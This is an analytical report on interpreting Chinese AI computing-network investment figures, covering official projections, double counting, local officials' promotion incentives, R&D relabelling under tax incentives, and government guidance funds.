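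Later official statements don't settle the matter. On 18 June an NDRC spokesperson said that market forces would play a decisive role in the computing network, China Daily reported. In late August the commission was still devising a way to finance the wider infrastructure programme that includes the network, according to Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026). Both statements are a little hard to reconcile with a plan funded mainly by sovereign debt. But Bloomberg had warned that the details could change, and the central government could still pay for one part of the network while companies pay for the rest. A bond issue earmarked for computing, or a line for it in the central budget, would be evidence of central funding.

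Bloomberg's later coverage soon dropped some of this caution. On 8 July, *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) cited Bloomberg's earlier report but stated that China "is allocating" roughly 2 trillion yuan. An analyst who read only the July story would mistake a draft for a budget decision.

The 80 per cent goal may be better evidence of Beijing's aims than the total is. Bloomberg's sources said that the plan would rely on local suppliers such as Huawei for at least 80 per cent of technology such as AI chips, which would largely shut out Nvidia and AMD. Gao described a survey of 60 executives whose firms, choosing for themselves, were spending 30 per cent of their AI accelerator budgets on Chinese products and planned to raise that to 46 per cent within a year. These were software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies,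 so they aren't a perfect comparison with state telecom operators. Still, one would expect a government that wants independence from foreign chips to push buyers well beyond what they would choose. The goal fits local and commercial motives poorly, but it can't rule out the frontier explanation, since frontier research may need Chinese chips too.

Two trillion yuan over five years averages 400 billion yuan a year, or about $59 billion. Trivium compared this with the $760 billion that it expected the largest American cloud companies to invest in 2026 alone, and called the Chinese sum "peanuts". The American figure is nearly thirteen times the Chinese one, but the two aren't directly comparable. Bloomberg's figure for China leaves out private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, while the American figure consists of private firms' spending. Chinese data centres also cost less to build. BOFIT's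 *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) reported that the consultancy Rhodium Group, comparing companies with companies, put American data-centre investment in 2025 at about ten times China's, so the gap is large by either measure.

### The 4 trillion yuan projection

On 31 July, seven weeks after Bloomberg's report, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi told a press conference that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). That averages 800 billion yuan a year, twice Bloomberg's figure, but the difference does not by itself show that Beijing doubled its plan over the summer.

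Jiang's wording in Chinese was more careful. The business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026) quoted Jiang as saying that "relevant institutions", which were not named, had calculated the sum. Xinhua's English report omitted them. By late August, state television was reporting that the NDRC had "made clear" that the investment would come, under a headline that began "Good news!" Chinese media had also made the forecast sound more official, much as Bloomberg did with the draft plan.

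Jiang said that computing investment came mainly from enterprises and would therefore create a great deal of room for private capital. The state television report *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (央视, 2026) also named enterprises as the investors. "Enterprises" would include state-owned companies such as China Mobile. Similarly, CSET's translators note that "social capital" in the 2025 guidelines covers state-owned companies and state banks as well as private investors. An analyst therefore can't tell from these terms how much of the 4 trillion yuan private firms would pay.

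Jiang promised only that the NDRC would strengthen planning guidance and help secure the inputs that projects need, which in Chinese policy language usually means things like land and energy. Jiang announced no contribution from the central government. Neither Jiang nor Bloomberg described the 4 trillion as Bloomberg's figure of 2 trillion from the state plus another 2 trillion from private firms, although those amounts add up.

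The projection may not require companies to change their plans. According to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026), Rhodium expected 13 Chinese firms to invest 932 billion yuan in AI infrastructure in 2026. If they invested the same amount every year through 2030, they would spend almost 4.7 trillion yuan. Rhodium and the unnamed institutions may count different things, so the difference between their totals means little. The phrase "new direct investment" is also vague, since it could mean all the investment made in those five years or only the amount above some baseline.

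Beijing also has a reason to publicise big numbers that has little to do with AI, which is to encourage investment and support growth. Computing is one of the "Six Networks", along with water, power, communications, underground pipes and logistics, and Xinhua describes the programme as part of an effort to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth. When a government wants companies to invest, an encouraging forecast is a policy signal. Jiang's 4 trillion yuan figure is decent evidence that the central government would welcome a lot of computing investment, but only weak evidence of what it wants the computing for.

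### Counting the same money twice

The same money can appear in several headlines as it moves from a fund to a company to a building site. Suppose a central fund puts 1 billion yuan into a city's guidance fund, which announces a total size of 4 billion. The city's fund then invests 2 billion in a new computing company. A telecom operator invests 3 billion and takes control, and a bank lends 5 billion. The company announces a 10 billion yuan project. When the building is finished, the operator includes all 10 billion in its group's capital expenditure (capex), the money spent on long-lived assets such as factories and servers.

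A journalist who added up the announcements would get 25 billion yuan (1, 4, 10 and 10 billion), but the equipment and buildings cost 10 billion. An analyst can avoid this overcounting by counting money only at the point where someone buys the assets, which gives the amount invested. Tracing the money back to its original payers shows who bore the cost, and in this example the central fund provided at most a tenth. Adding figures from the two methods gives a meaningless number.

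State television's August report lists the value of signed projects alongside company spending. It cites 13 computing projects worth 136.1 billion yuan that Inner Mongolia had signed that month, as well as half-year spending by the telecom operators and quarterly spending by Tencent. If firms like these are behind some of the Inner Mongolian projects, the same money will be counted once when a project is signed and again, perhaps two years later, in a company's accounts.

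National forecasts can overlap in the same way. Caixin put projected five-year investment in all six networks at 25 trillion yuan, which presumably includes the 4 trillion for computing. 国民经略 lists more than 5 trillion yuan for the power grid. Bloomberg's sources said that including the grid could take the data-centre plan to at least 5 trillion yuan, so adding that figure to the grid forecast would count much of the grid twice. 国民经略 also lists 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure, from a telecommunications plan that may cover some of the same computing centres.

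Comparing an annual figure with a multi-year total can show that the two measure different things. China Daily reported that the NDRC's head, Zheng Shanjie, estimated investment for 2026 at more than 7 trillion yuan. Five years at that rate would total more than 35 trillion, far above the 25 trillion projected for the whole period. Investment might fall sharply after 2026, but more likely Zheng's estimate covered the six networks "and related key areas". 国民经略 left out those last words and gave 7 trillion for the networks alone.

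### When prices rise faster than purchases

Spending figures can mislead when prices change, even if buyers have certainly spent the money. For example, BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that China imported $362 billion of integrated circuits and microassemblies in the first seven months of 2026, 58 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. The number of integrated circuits imported rose by only about 8 per cent.

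A year earlier the value must have been about $229 billion (362 divided by 1.58). At that year's average price, 8 per cent more chips would have cost about $247 billion. Larger volume therefore explains roughly $18 billion, or about a seventh, of the $133 billion increase. The other $115 billion reflects a rise of about 46 per cent in the average price per chip (1.58 divided by 1.08). These figures are approximate, because the value includes microassemblies and the volume does not.

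Part of the higher average comes from the price of computer memory, which BOFIT says rose sharply as the big manufacturers shifted their capacity to AI servers. Paying much more for the same memory as last year is not a sign of greater ambition.

The 8 per cent rise in units may understate the growth in China's chip purchases, because customs officers count a cheap power-control chip and an advanced AI processor as one unit each. If importers bought fewer cheap chips and more expensive ones, the average price would rise even if no chip's price changed, and the computing power they imported could grow by much more than 8 per cent. Prices for identical products would show how much of the rise in the average came from this shift and how much from higher prices. Many imported chips also leave China inside phones and computers made for export, so the $362 billion doesn't measure the country's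 AI build-out.

Rising costs also affect company budgets. In the survey Gao described, 80 per cent of the executives said their infrastructure spending was over budget in 2026, mostly because AI projects were expensive. Their firms' willingness to keep buying at higher prices shows that they valued the equipment, but it is poor evidence that Beijing's aims had changed.

### A checklist for any headline figure

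1. Find the earliest statement of the number, in Chinese if possible, and note who calculated it and whether the speaker said "estimate", "attract", "sign" or "spend".
2. Place it on the ladder, and look for the document that would prove the next stage.
3. Write down which years and which assets it covers, and whether it includes "related" investment.
4. Divide it by the number of years, then compare the result with what the same investors already spend.
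5. Name the payers, keeping central government money apart from that of local governments, state-owned companies and private firms.
6. Before adding it to another figure, check whether one already contains the other.
7. Look for a physical quantity, such as chips or petaflops, to see how much of any increase is price.

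## Why local officials invest when Beijing names a priority

Local officials start many of China's industrial projects, and their careers and budgets give them reasons to build whatever Beijing favours, whether or not they share its aims. Knowing who funded a project therefore doesn't show what the funders hoped to get from it.

### The promotion tournament

Officials of the same rank, such as the mayors of a province's cities, compete for a few higher posts in what economists call a promotion tournament. Their superiors judge them partly on local results. These results include investment, industrial upgrading and fiscal revenue, according to Stanford SCCEI, and superiors compare officials with nearby peers.

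Because mayors are judged against one another, a mayor who builds nothing can fall behind. Suppose ten mayors are competing for two posts and one of them builds an industrial park. The other nine drop in the ranking unless they build something too. If they all build similar parks, the ranking returns to what it was, but the province now has ten parks. The number of parks therefore depends on how many mayors are competing as well as on how much their superiors wanted parks.

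Provincial governments also rank their counties, and Zhang (2023), in *Contest in Multitasking*, collected the rules they use. In 2008 Anhui province sorted 61 counties into three classes by location and resources, so that poor counties would not compete directly with rich ones. It scored them on 25 economic and social indicators and named nine winners in each of the first two classes and four in the third. Economic growth dominated most provinces' schemes until about 2018, when many began giving more weight to other goals, especially the environment. Gansu made the change in 2019. A county head there may now gain less from growth, but a project that looks both modern and green would probably score well under either set of rules.

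Short terms in office make building more attractive. City leaders serve five-year terms, and many move to another post sooner. Construction adds to a city's GDP while it is under way, even if nobody uses the building afterwards. A mayor who starts a computing centre in the first year can therefore report higher investment in the second and third, and leave in the fourth. The successor inherits the loan repayments and any empty halls, but would get little credit for rescuing somebody else's project and may prefer to start a new one.

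Luo and colleagues found signs that prefecture leaders care about personal credit. After a leader left office, policies that had begun in that prefecture spread to other places 41.6 per cent more slowly and the pace never recovered, apparently because the leader had been promoting them.

Liu (2026), in *Motivating Careerists*, models a setting in which superiors can see that an official has adopted a policy but not how it turned out. The official privately learns whether a reform suits the place. An unsuitable reform always fails, while a suitable one succeeds with a probability equal to the official's effort, e. This effort lowers the official's utility by e²/λ, so a higher λ makes effort less burdensome.

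Suppose, with made-up numbers, that success is worth 1 to the official, failure −1 and doing nothing 0, and that λ is 0.5. Superiors then offer a career reward worth 1.5. If they give it for adopting the reform, the official will adopt even a doomed one, because 1.5 − 1 is more than 0. The official will also put an effort of only 0.5 into a suitable reform, since the reward comes whether or not it succeeds. If they give the reward only for success, the official turns down the doomed reform and raises the effort on a suitable one to 0.875.

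In Liu's theoretical model, superiors always do worst when they see only the official's choice. Short terms could produce much the same situation in practice. Provincial leaders who promote a mayor in the fourth year can see that the computing centre exists, but may have little idea whether it will find customers.

### The dispute over promotion

Researchers disagree about how much economic results determine promotions. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) studied China's top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. They found that leaders whose provinces had stronger economic performance were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average performance over a leader's tenure mattered more than performance in a single year. This should discourage a last-minute burst of spending, but it gives leaders no reason to care how their provinces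 perform after they leave.

In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) found no evidence that strong growth had earned Central Committee members a higher rank at any Party congress since the reform era began. They combined members' biographies with a statistical method for ranks that outsiders can only partly observe. Ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected all played a substantial part in members' rank.

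The two findings are partly compatible, because Li and Zhou measured whether provincial leaders were promoted or left office, while Shih and colleagues measured rank within the national elite. MacroPolo, a research group on China's politics and economy, concluded that factional ties strongly help officials reach the Central Committee, while growth and revenue appear to matter more for lower-level officials.

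The evidence conflicts for prefectures, the tier to which Qingyang belongs. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, Wiebe (2021) expected to find a tournament among prefecture leaders but found no correlation between growth and promotion. Luo and colleagues found a positive relationship for leaders of the same rank throughout 2004 to 2020, although it weakened in the later years. Even a firm correlation would leave some doubt about whether growth causes promotion, since superiors may send officials they already favour to places that are about to grow.

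The dispute matters less for judging an investment than it might seem, because mayors act on what they believe their superiors reward and can't test those beliefs statistically. If revenue counts for more than growth, as Shih and colleagues found among top officials, a mayor still has a reason to attract taxpaying firms. If personal ties count for most, officials without them may have a greater need for visible achievements. One study found that city leaders who shared a home town, college or former workplace with provincial officials followed their superiors' choice of industries less closely than other city leaders did.

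The strong version of the theory, in which the leader of the fastest-growing city is promoted and everyone knows this is the rule, is the part most in doubt. An analyst shouldn't assume it when explaining investment in a particular data centre.

### Taxes, jobs, land and bonds

Officials who expect no promotion still need revenue for their budgets. Local governments keep a share of the value-added tax and company income tax that firms in their territory pay, so a city loses revenue when a factory moves elsewhere. It also loses jobs, and unemployment can quickly become a political problem for a mayor.

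Land gives cities another reason to build. Many sell industrial plots cheaply to attract firms, hoping to recover the money through taxes and higher prices for nearby residential and commercial land. Poor cities, which can't give up tax revenue as easily as wealthy ones, may have little to offer firms except land and power. Gansu's discounts on land for data centres fit this pattern.

A project in a favoured industry can help a city to borrow. Provinces issue special-purpose bonds, partly on behalf of their cities, for public projects that are supposed to earn money. Beijing limits the total and decides what kinds of project qualify. A city may have a better claim to a share of the bond money if it can describe its industrial park as digital infrastructure, even if the roads and pipes are the same. Cities have had more reason to look for projects that qualify, including AI ones, since the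 property slump cut their income from land sales.

These fiscal motives are strongest just after a policy signal, when grants, bond quotas and investors are moving towards the named industry. A mayor who doubts that the city needs a computing centre may still apply for funding because the money would otherwise go elsewhere. Career and fiscal motives therefore both favour investing, and an outsider can seldom tell them apart. We don't need to tell them apart to judge what Beijing wants, since neither motive requires the mayor to know why Beijing chose the industry.

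### From invention to obedience

Luo and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on how the relationship between central and local policy has changed. They assembled about 3.7 million documents, 422,000 of them from the central government. From prefectures' annual reports for 2004 to 2020, they extracted the names of policies that officials said they had carried out, leaving out plans for the coming year. They kept specific policies, such as the "river chief scheme", which makes particular officials responsible for particular rivers, and discarded vague slogans such as "promoting environmental protection". They then searched documents going back to 1980 to find where each policy first appeared.

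This gave 115,679 policies. The 82 per cent share that began locally can mislead because it counts each policy once, however few places adopted it. Almost a third of the local policies never spread beyond the place where they began, while the average central policy reached about 16 prefectures within three years. In a typical year, about 63 per cent of the policies that a prefecture carried out were local in origin and had no central endorsement. The share that began locally also depends on how a policy is defined, and fell to 64 per cent when the researchers took policy names from document titles instead.

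Policies that the central government had already promoted made up about 30 per cent of a prefecture's portfolio before 2012 and 42 per cent between 2013 and 2020, a rise of 12 percentage points, or 40 per cent in relative terms. New central policies used to reach about ten prefectures each within three years, and after 2013 they reached nearly three times as many. This was still fewer than one prefecture in ten, so most local governments did not adopt most central initiatives, at least at first. Those that did copied the central wording more closely than before.

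Luo and colleagues gave each prefecture leader two scores to see what superiors rewarded. The innovation score covers policies that began locally. For each policy, the researchers divided the number of prefectures that eventually adopted it by the leader's position in the order of adoption, then averaged the results. If a policy eventually spread to 100 prefectures, the first leader to adopt it gets 100 for that policy, and the tenth gets 10. The compliance score applies the same formula to central policies.

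They then compared leaders who were promoted at the end of their terms with leaders who weren't, holding local GDP growth constant. Before 2013, a leader whose innovation score was one standard deviation higher was 8.2 per cent more likely to be promoted, and compliance made no detectable difference. After 2013, innovation stopped mattering, and a leader whose compliance score was one standard deviation higher was 7.8 per cent more likely to be promoted. These effects are modest, and compliance is clearly not the only thing that counts, but an ambitious official would have good reason to notice the change.

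Luo and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to Xi Jinping, who became Party leader in late 2012 and wanted local governments to carry out central orders more faithfully, though they acknowledge that economic conditions were also changing in those years. They found no link between either score and corruption investigations, which suggests that rewards influenced officials more than this kind of punishment did.

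Industries that the centre had promoted were 18 to 22 per cent less suited to the prefectures that adopted them than industries chosen without central involvement. Luo and colleagues measured suitability by the strength of an industry's local suppliers and how much companies had already invested there. The gap was just as wide among policies that offered subsidies, so the poorly suited policies can't all have been paperwork written to please Beijing. After the centre endorsed a policy that had begun locally, it suited the next places to adopt it much less well than it had suited the early ones. The researchers think that many of the later adopters were signalling loyalty.

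Wind power is one example. The industry first grew in the windy north-west, where land was cheap. After 2013, central directives pushed it into provinces such as Hunan and Hubei, which had weak wind and too few transmission lines, and some of the wind farms there stood idle.

### Copying superiors and copying neighbours

Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, reached a similar conclusion about obedience with a different method. They used language models to record which industries each of 768,000 policy documents targeted. In an average year, a city targeted only about 7 per cent of all industries. Because cities were this selective, a match between their choices and Beijing's is some evidence of obedience.

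Before 2013, a city's choices had no clear statistical link to the central government's once the researchers controlled for the province's choices. After that, the link became positive and significant. Cities still followed their provinces more closely than they followed Beijing, as expected given that provincial leaders control city officials' promotions. A city in Gansu that takes up an industry may therefore be responding directly to the provincial government in Lanzhou rather than to Beijing.

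Fang and colleagues also found that poorer cities copied their superiors more, as did cities in provinces with many other cities, where more officials compete for the same posts. A city's targets moved closer to those of its superiors in the year it changed leaders, perhaps because newcomers wanted to show loyalty. Well-connected leaders copied less. Leaders who moved from one city to another tended to bring industries with them, so some choices reflect what a mayor already knows how to do.

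Cities also copy one another, and over the two decades those in the same province came to target increasingly similar industries. Fang and colleagues ranked the cities by when they first targeted each industry. A new policy attracted capital in the pioneering cities, but it attracted less in later cities, where the new firms were also smaller. Firms' revenue and profit rose in the pioneering cities, but rose less or even fell in the later ones. The later cities were also less likely to choose industries in which they had an advantage, and they relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land than on research support or help with building supply chains.

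Fang and colleagues suggest that too many firms may have crowded into the same markets, and that the later cities may also have been worse at running the policies. They call their findings descriptive because cities don't choose industries at random, and a city that starts late may have been heading for weaker results anyway.

Luo and colleagues also found that when two prefecture leaders had similar backgrounds, and so were probably competing for the same jobs, their policies became slightly less alike. This seems hard to reconcile with imitation, but adopting a rival's idea would have improved the rival's record. No competing mayor gets the credit when a city adopts a priority that Beijing has named. The effect was small throughout, and the researchers found that the reluctance to copy rivals faded after 2013, but it offers one reason why cities crowd into an industry more readily after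 the central government endorses it.

Losses in cities that imitate others are poor evidence that Beijing is making a sacrifice. Dozens of unprofitable computing centres could result from mayors following their superiors and neighbours into an industry that didn't suit their cities, with Beijing paying only part of the cost. The losses don't necessarily show that Beijing wants AI at almost any price.

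### What an analyst can learn from obedient officials

When local officials follow Beijing more closely, their spending is better evidence of which industries Beijing favours. To use invented numbers, suppose a city has a 10 per cent chance of backing an industry that Beijing doesn't favour. Under loose control, Beijing's favour might raise that chance only to 15 per cent. Seeing the city back the industry would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would move an analyst from even odds that Beijing favours the industry to 60 per cent. If stricter control raises the city's chance of backing it to 40 per cent, the ratio is 4 and the analyst moves from even odds to 80 per cent. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that the real ratio rose after 2013.

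Local spending reveals little about a sector such as computing, because central documents already name it as a priority. It is more useful when a plan lists dozens of industries without ranking them. Local officials attend internal meetings, receive inspection teams and hear which targets their superiors ask about. If they fund five of the listed industries and ignore twenty others, they have probably learned something about Beijing's priorities that the plan doesn't show. They can also misread the signals, and if they copy one another's mistakes, a wrong guess can look like a consensus.

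Local investment doesn't show why central leaders want a project, because an obedient mayor will build the same computing centre whatever its purpose. Stricter control can even make local spending less informative. A city's spending showed what people there thought would work when mayors had more freedom, but not when a mayor is complying to show loyalty.

An analyst can learn more about purpose by comparing the centre's choices with those of local governments. Luo and colleagues found that central officials were more likely than local ones to promote industries that the US government lists as critical supply chains, which include information technology, energy, minerals and public health. Central officials were no more likely to pick industries in which China's export position would later improve most. This suggests that security is especially important in central policy, although the evidence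 concerns industrial policy in general, not AI in particular.

Local spending is a particularly bad guide to how much the centre wants something. Suppose central leaders would be satisfied with computing centres in 20 cities. If a fifth of China's roughly 330 cities decide they need one to keep up, about 66 will be built, and an analyst who infers Beijing's wishes from the total will overestimate them more than threefold. The ministries' warning in 2021 against a rush to build computing hubs suggests that they anticipated this kind of overbuilding.

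Observers can also underestimate Beijing's intent. The officials Liu describes adopt a policy for show and then put too little effort into it. A city might announce an AI strategy and put up a building, but neglect the engineers and customers who would make it useful. Central leaders may want working AI services much more than the results suggest. Counting policies doesn't measure effort either, since a city can match Beijing's list of industries exactly while spending almost nothing on some of them.

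Checking whether a project suits its location can help explain why officials backed it. Data centres are cheaper to run in a cool place with reliable electricity, so a city with a cool climate and spare wind power has ordinary commercial reasons to build one. If a hot city with expensive power and no obvious customers builds one, its officials are more likely to be obeying Beijing or trying to advance their careers. Many such projects would be good evidence that Beijing had sent a strong signal, but they would not show what it wanted the computing power for.

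### Whether Beijing owns the result

One objection is that this account understates the central government's responsibility. The Party designed the tournament among local officials and controls their promotions, and after 2013 officials' rewards changed in the direction its leaders wanted. If those leaders know that mayors overspend on named priorities and keep naming them, they have arguably chosen the extra spending. Some economists go further and argue that the overinvestment is deliberate.

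Beijing is responsible for the system, but people can be responsible for results they did not aim for. Managers who pay sales staff on commission know that some of them will pester customers. They keep the commission because it raises sales, though they would prefer those sales without the pestering. Central leaders may likewise accept surplus computing centres as an unwanted side effect of getting local governments to act quickly.

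The tournament also serves many goals, so central leaders can't easily weaken it to prevent surplus data centres without losing some control over policy on pollution or grain. Their decision to keep it is evidence, at most, that they prefer the whole system, waste included, to the alternatives they think they have. It is very weak evidence of how many data centres they want. Beijing also doesn't write every rule, since provinces choose the indicators they use to rank their counties.

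Luo and colleagues roughly estimate that centralisation since 2013 has cost about 580 billion yuan of industrial output a year by steering places into unsuitable industries, and has gained about 121 billion by reducing harmful rivalry between officials. The estimate leaves out benefits such as national security. If it is even roughly right, central leaders either value obedience and security enough to accept the loss or don't know how large it is. An analyst could call the loss a deliberate sacrifice only in the first case, and even then it would be a sacrifice for control in general.

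The objection is stronger when central leaders can see an excess and easily stop it. If they refuse approvals and bonds for surplus computing centres, they probably didn't want the surplus. If they go years without using these powers, they at least tolerate it, and if they also promote the mayors who built the most, it starts to look intentional. A late correction is harder to interpret, because leaders may have learned of the problem late or waited until they had the capacity they wanted.

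A change to the promotion tournament that applied to only one industry would reveal more about Beijing's intent. If Beijing began judging provincial leaders on how much computing power they installed, the extra construction would be much closer to something it had ordered. If it judged them on how many local firms used AI, that would also be evidence of what the computing power was for.

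## How firms and state funds respond to subsidies

When governments offer land, grants and tax breaks, a company may start something new, or it may carry on as before and relabel its spending, which means reporting ordinary spending under a heading that earns a subsidy or tax cut. Relabelling raises the reported total for a favoured activity without funding any more of it, so an analyst who takes the total at face value will overestimate how much has changed.

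### The tax cut for research

Some of the best evidence comes from InnoCom, a national programme that cuts income tax for high-tech companies. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines the programme using tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year.

Qualifying companies pay income tax at 15 per cent instead of the standard 25. To qualify, they must spend at least a set share of their sales on research and development. From 2008 the share was 6 per cent for companies with sales below 50 million yuan, 4 per cent for sales between 50 and 200 million, and 3 per cent for larger companies. They must also meet minimums for graduate staff and for sales of high-tech products, but officials find these harder to check. The lower rate applies to all of a company's profit, so a small increase in research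 spending can save a lot of tax.

Suppose a firm has sales of 300 million yuan, a profit of 30 million and a research budget of 7.5 million, which is 2.5 per cent of sales. It needs 9 million to reach the 3 per cent threshold, so its accountant moves 1.5 million yuan of managers' salaries and travel costs to the research heading. Total costs and profit stay the same, but the tax bill falls from 7.5 million to 4.5 million without any new research. The firm must meet the conditions for three years before it qualifies, so the accountant would probably have to move costs again before the first saving arrives.

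The firm could also reach the threshold honestly, by spending another 1.5 million yuan on real research. Its profit would fall to 28.5 million and its tax to about 4.3 million, leaving 24.2 million after tax instead of 22.5 million. It would come out ahead even if the research were worthless. In fact it could waste up to about 3.5 million yuan on useless research and still gain from the tax cut. (These sums ignore the cost of applying and any other tax breaks.)

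Chen and colleagues found that firms clustered just above the thresholds, large firms at 3 per cent and medium-sized ones at 4 per cent. Neither group clustered at the other's threshold. Large foreign-owned companies showed no clear cluster before 2008, when they already paid low tax rates, but began to cluster at 3 per cent once they lost those rates. This pattern is hard to explain except by the tax cut.

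Honest firms would cluster too, so the researchers looked at other costs for signs of false reporting. Chinese accounting standards treated research as a type of administrative expense, which made it easy to relabel other administrative costs as research. Inventing purchases was harder, because the tax authorities kept invoices from both sides of a sale. Among large firms, other administrative costs dropped at the threshold by 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending the firms needed to qualify. Some of the drop could be innocent, for instance if firms had begun to record research costs more carefully.

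To estimate total relabelling, Chen and colleagues fitted a model of firms' choices to the large firms, which did more than 80 per cent of the research. They estimated that relabelling made up 24.2 per cent of reported research spending on average, ranging from about 4 per cent at the tenth percentile of firms to 42 per cent at the ninetieth. Real research also grew, by about 16 per cent at the median firm that responded to the tax cut. In the model, firms relabel only to reach a threshold, so the estimate does not mean that a quarter of all research reported in China is false. The data are also old, and firms may behave differently now.

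Firms did more research, as the central government wanted, but the increase was smaller than the reported figures suggest. The gap may widen as Beijing strengthens the incentives. In a simulation with a 6 per cent threshold and a special tax rate cut from 21 to 10 per cent, the relabelled share rose by almost 10 percentage points. Something similar could happen with AI. If the subsidy for AI research is large enough, some companies will probably relabel ordinary software spending to claim it.

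### Which companies receive grants

Cash grants are easier to trace than tax cuts, because companies listed on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose them since 2007. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, analysed the disclosures up to 2018. The annual total rose from $4 billion to $29 billion over that period, and every level of government contributed, from the centre to villages. The researchers sorted the grants by stated purpose, using a language model and a team of assistants who corrected its output. The largest category was "unknown", because companies had often written little more than "government subsidy".

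Branstetter and colleagues then estimated each company's productivity, meaning its sales relative to the labour, capital and materials it used. Companies that received grants tended to be larger and more profitable but less productive. Their productivity fell slightly further after they received the money. Grants for research and innovation had no detectable effect on productivity or, more surprisingly, on the companies' research spending. Employment rose in the year of a grant and fell in the next, possibly because some companies hired people temporarily to qualify.

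Interviews with consultants and managers in three eastern cities help explain why a grant's label can mean so little. Many companies hire brokers who search for programmes, fill in the forms and take a percentage of any grant they win. A manager may know only vaguely which programme is paying or what it is meant to achieve. Even a company that spends a research grant on research can spend its own research money on something else.

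The study covers only direct grants to listed companies, leaving out tax breaks, cheap loans and most of China's firms. Branstetter and colleagues describe their analysis as largely descriptive. For example, if officials give money to companies that are already in trouble, productivity may keep falling because of that trouble rather than the grant. Research on smaller firms has had mixed results. Branstetter and colleagues cite two studies of the same central fund for small technology firms. One found that the fund's grants raised productivity, while the other found no benefit to survival, patents or venture funding.

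Officials may have wanted higher productivity and failed to get it, or they may have cared more about jobs, which the grants did support for a while. Disappointing productivity is therefore not evidence that they didn't want it to rise. The disclosures are also a poor guide to the central government's priorities, since a county may have paid for a grant that sounds like national policy.

### Three ways to respond to a subsidy

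A company can falsely report an investment, make a real investment only to get the subsidy, or collect the subsidy for an investment it would have made anyway. All three look the same in investment totals, but each leaves different evidence.

| Response | Example, using the firm with sales of 300 million yuan | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| False reporting | It renames 1.5 million yuan of salaries and travel as research | Another cost falls by a similar amount, while staff, equipment and electricity use stay the same |
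| Real investment made only for the subsidy | It spends 1.5 million yuan on research it considers worthless | Spending stops just above the minimum and ends with the subsidy, and new equipment sits idle |
| Investment that would have happened anyway | It had already planned to spend 3.5 per cent of sales on research | Similar firms spend as much without the subsidy, or the firm signed its contracts before the policy existed |

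None of these signs is conclusive alone. Equipment can sit idle because a customer went bankrupt, and a research project can end because it succeeded. The best test compares firms that qualify for a subsidy with very similar firms that don't. Chen and colleagues could do this because the thresholds differed by firm size. If a subsidy is for a physical product, someone may need to count the products, since some Chinese manufacturers claimed subsidies for electric vehicles they never built. For services, it often helps to ask whether customers would pay the full price. A company that rents computing power with a city's vouchers might not rent any without them.

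Suppose companies report 10 billion yuan of new AI investment after a government offers 1 billion in subsidies. If 2 billion of that is relabelled spending and companies had already planned another 5 billion, the subsidy produced only 3 billion of new investment. The planned 5 billion is evidence of what companies thought would be profitable, while only the 1 billion in subsidies shows what the government was willing to pay.

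### How guidance funds work

A guidance fund buys shares in companies instead of giving them grants. In principle this should screen out companies that only want a subsidy, because professional investors choose the companies and lose money if they choose badly.

According to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a government typically starts a fund by setting a fundraising target, contributing perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of it and seeking the rest from other investors. These investors become limited partners and leave daily decisions to a general partner, which may be a private investment firm, a state-owned company or a body the government created for the purpose. Some funds buy shares in companies directly, while others invest through smaller sub-funds.

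The other investors are often state-owned too. In four provincial funds in Shandong, the government and provincial state-owned enterprises supplied about 81 per cent of the money. State money has since come to dominate China's primary market, where investors buy stakes in unlisted companies. Yue (2025) reported in *Balancing Safety, Returns, and Local Economic Benefits* that government investment funds provided more than 80 per cent of that market's funding. A fund may therefore reach its target without any private investor having judged its plans sound.

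Local governments created these funds partly to attract companies, a motive that had little to do with technology. Lin and Tang (2026), in *Government investment funds*, trace the boom to 2014, when the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered a clean-up of the tax breaks, subsidies and cheap land that cities used to attract companies. A fund gave cities a legal way to keep paying companies to come. Governments set up more than 400 funds in 2016, nearly 80 per cent of them at prefecture level or below.

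Lin and Tang found that provinces with weak industries and tight budgets had set up the most funds relative to the size of their economies, while richer provinces ranked in the middle or lower. This fits their explanation, though it is only a correlation. Luong and colleagues also point to central encouragement, loose regulation and imitation among local officials. On either account, the growth in funds after 2014 is poor evidence that Beijing had suddenly become more ambitious, since some of the money replaced older kinds of local support.

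Most local funds have a reinvestment rule, which requires a sub-fund to invest a certain amount in the place that contributed to it. Lin and Tang report requirements of between half and twice the local contribution. If a city puts 200 million yuan into a sub-fund of 1 billion and requires twice its contribution, the sub-fund must invest 400 million yuan locally, or 40 per cent of its money. Some cities count only investments in companies registered there, while others also accept outside companies that open a local subsidiary.

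A fund manager required to invest locally can do so fairly easily in Shenzhen or Shanghai. In a city with few promising companies, the manager has to back weak ones or persuade outsiders to move in. Funds often ask a company to relocate or build a factory in return for investment, so when a poor city's fund buys shares in an AI company, it may be paying for a branch office. Lin and Tang found that provincial and lower-level funds consistently made a high share of their investments in their home provinces.

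### What fund managers are afraid of

Governments judge funds on their financial returns and on whether they invested in the right industries, met the reinvestment rule, and brought in jobs and taxes. These goals can conflict because the most profitable company may be in another province.

Managers also worry about losing state assets. A private venture investor expects many investments to fail and hopes a few successes will cover the losses, but a state manager may have to explain each failure to auditors, finance officials and Party discipline inspectors. Many managers therefore avoid young companies. Luong and colleagues cite a 2018 report in which only 6 per cent of guidance-fund investments were at the seed stage and 19 per cent at the start-up stage, while nearly three-quarters were in expanding or mature companies.

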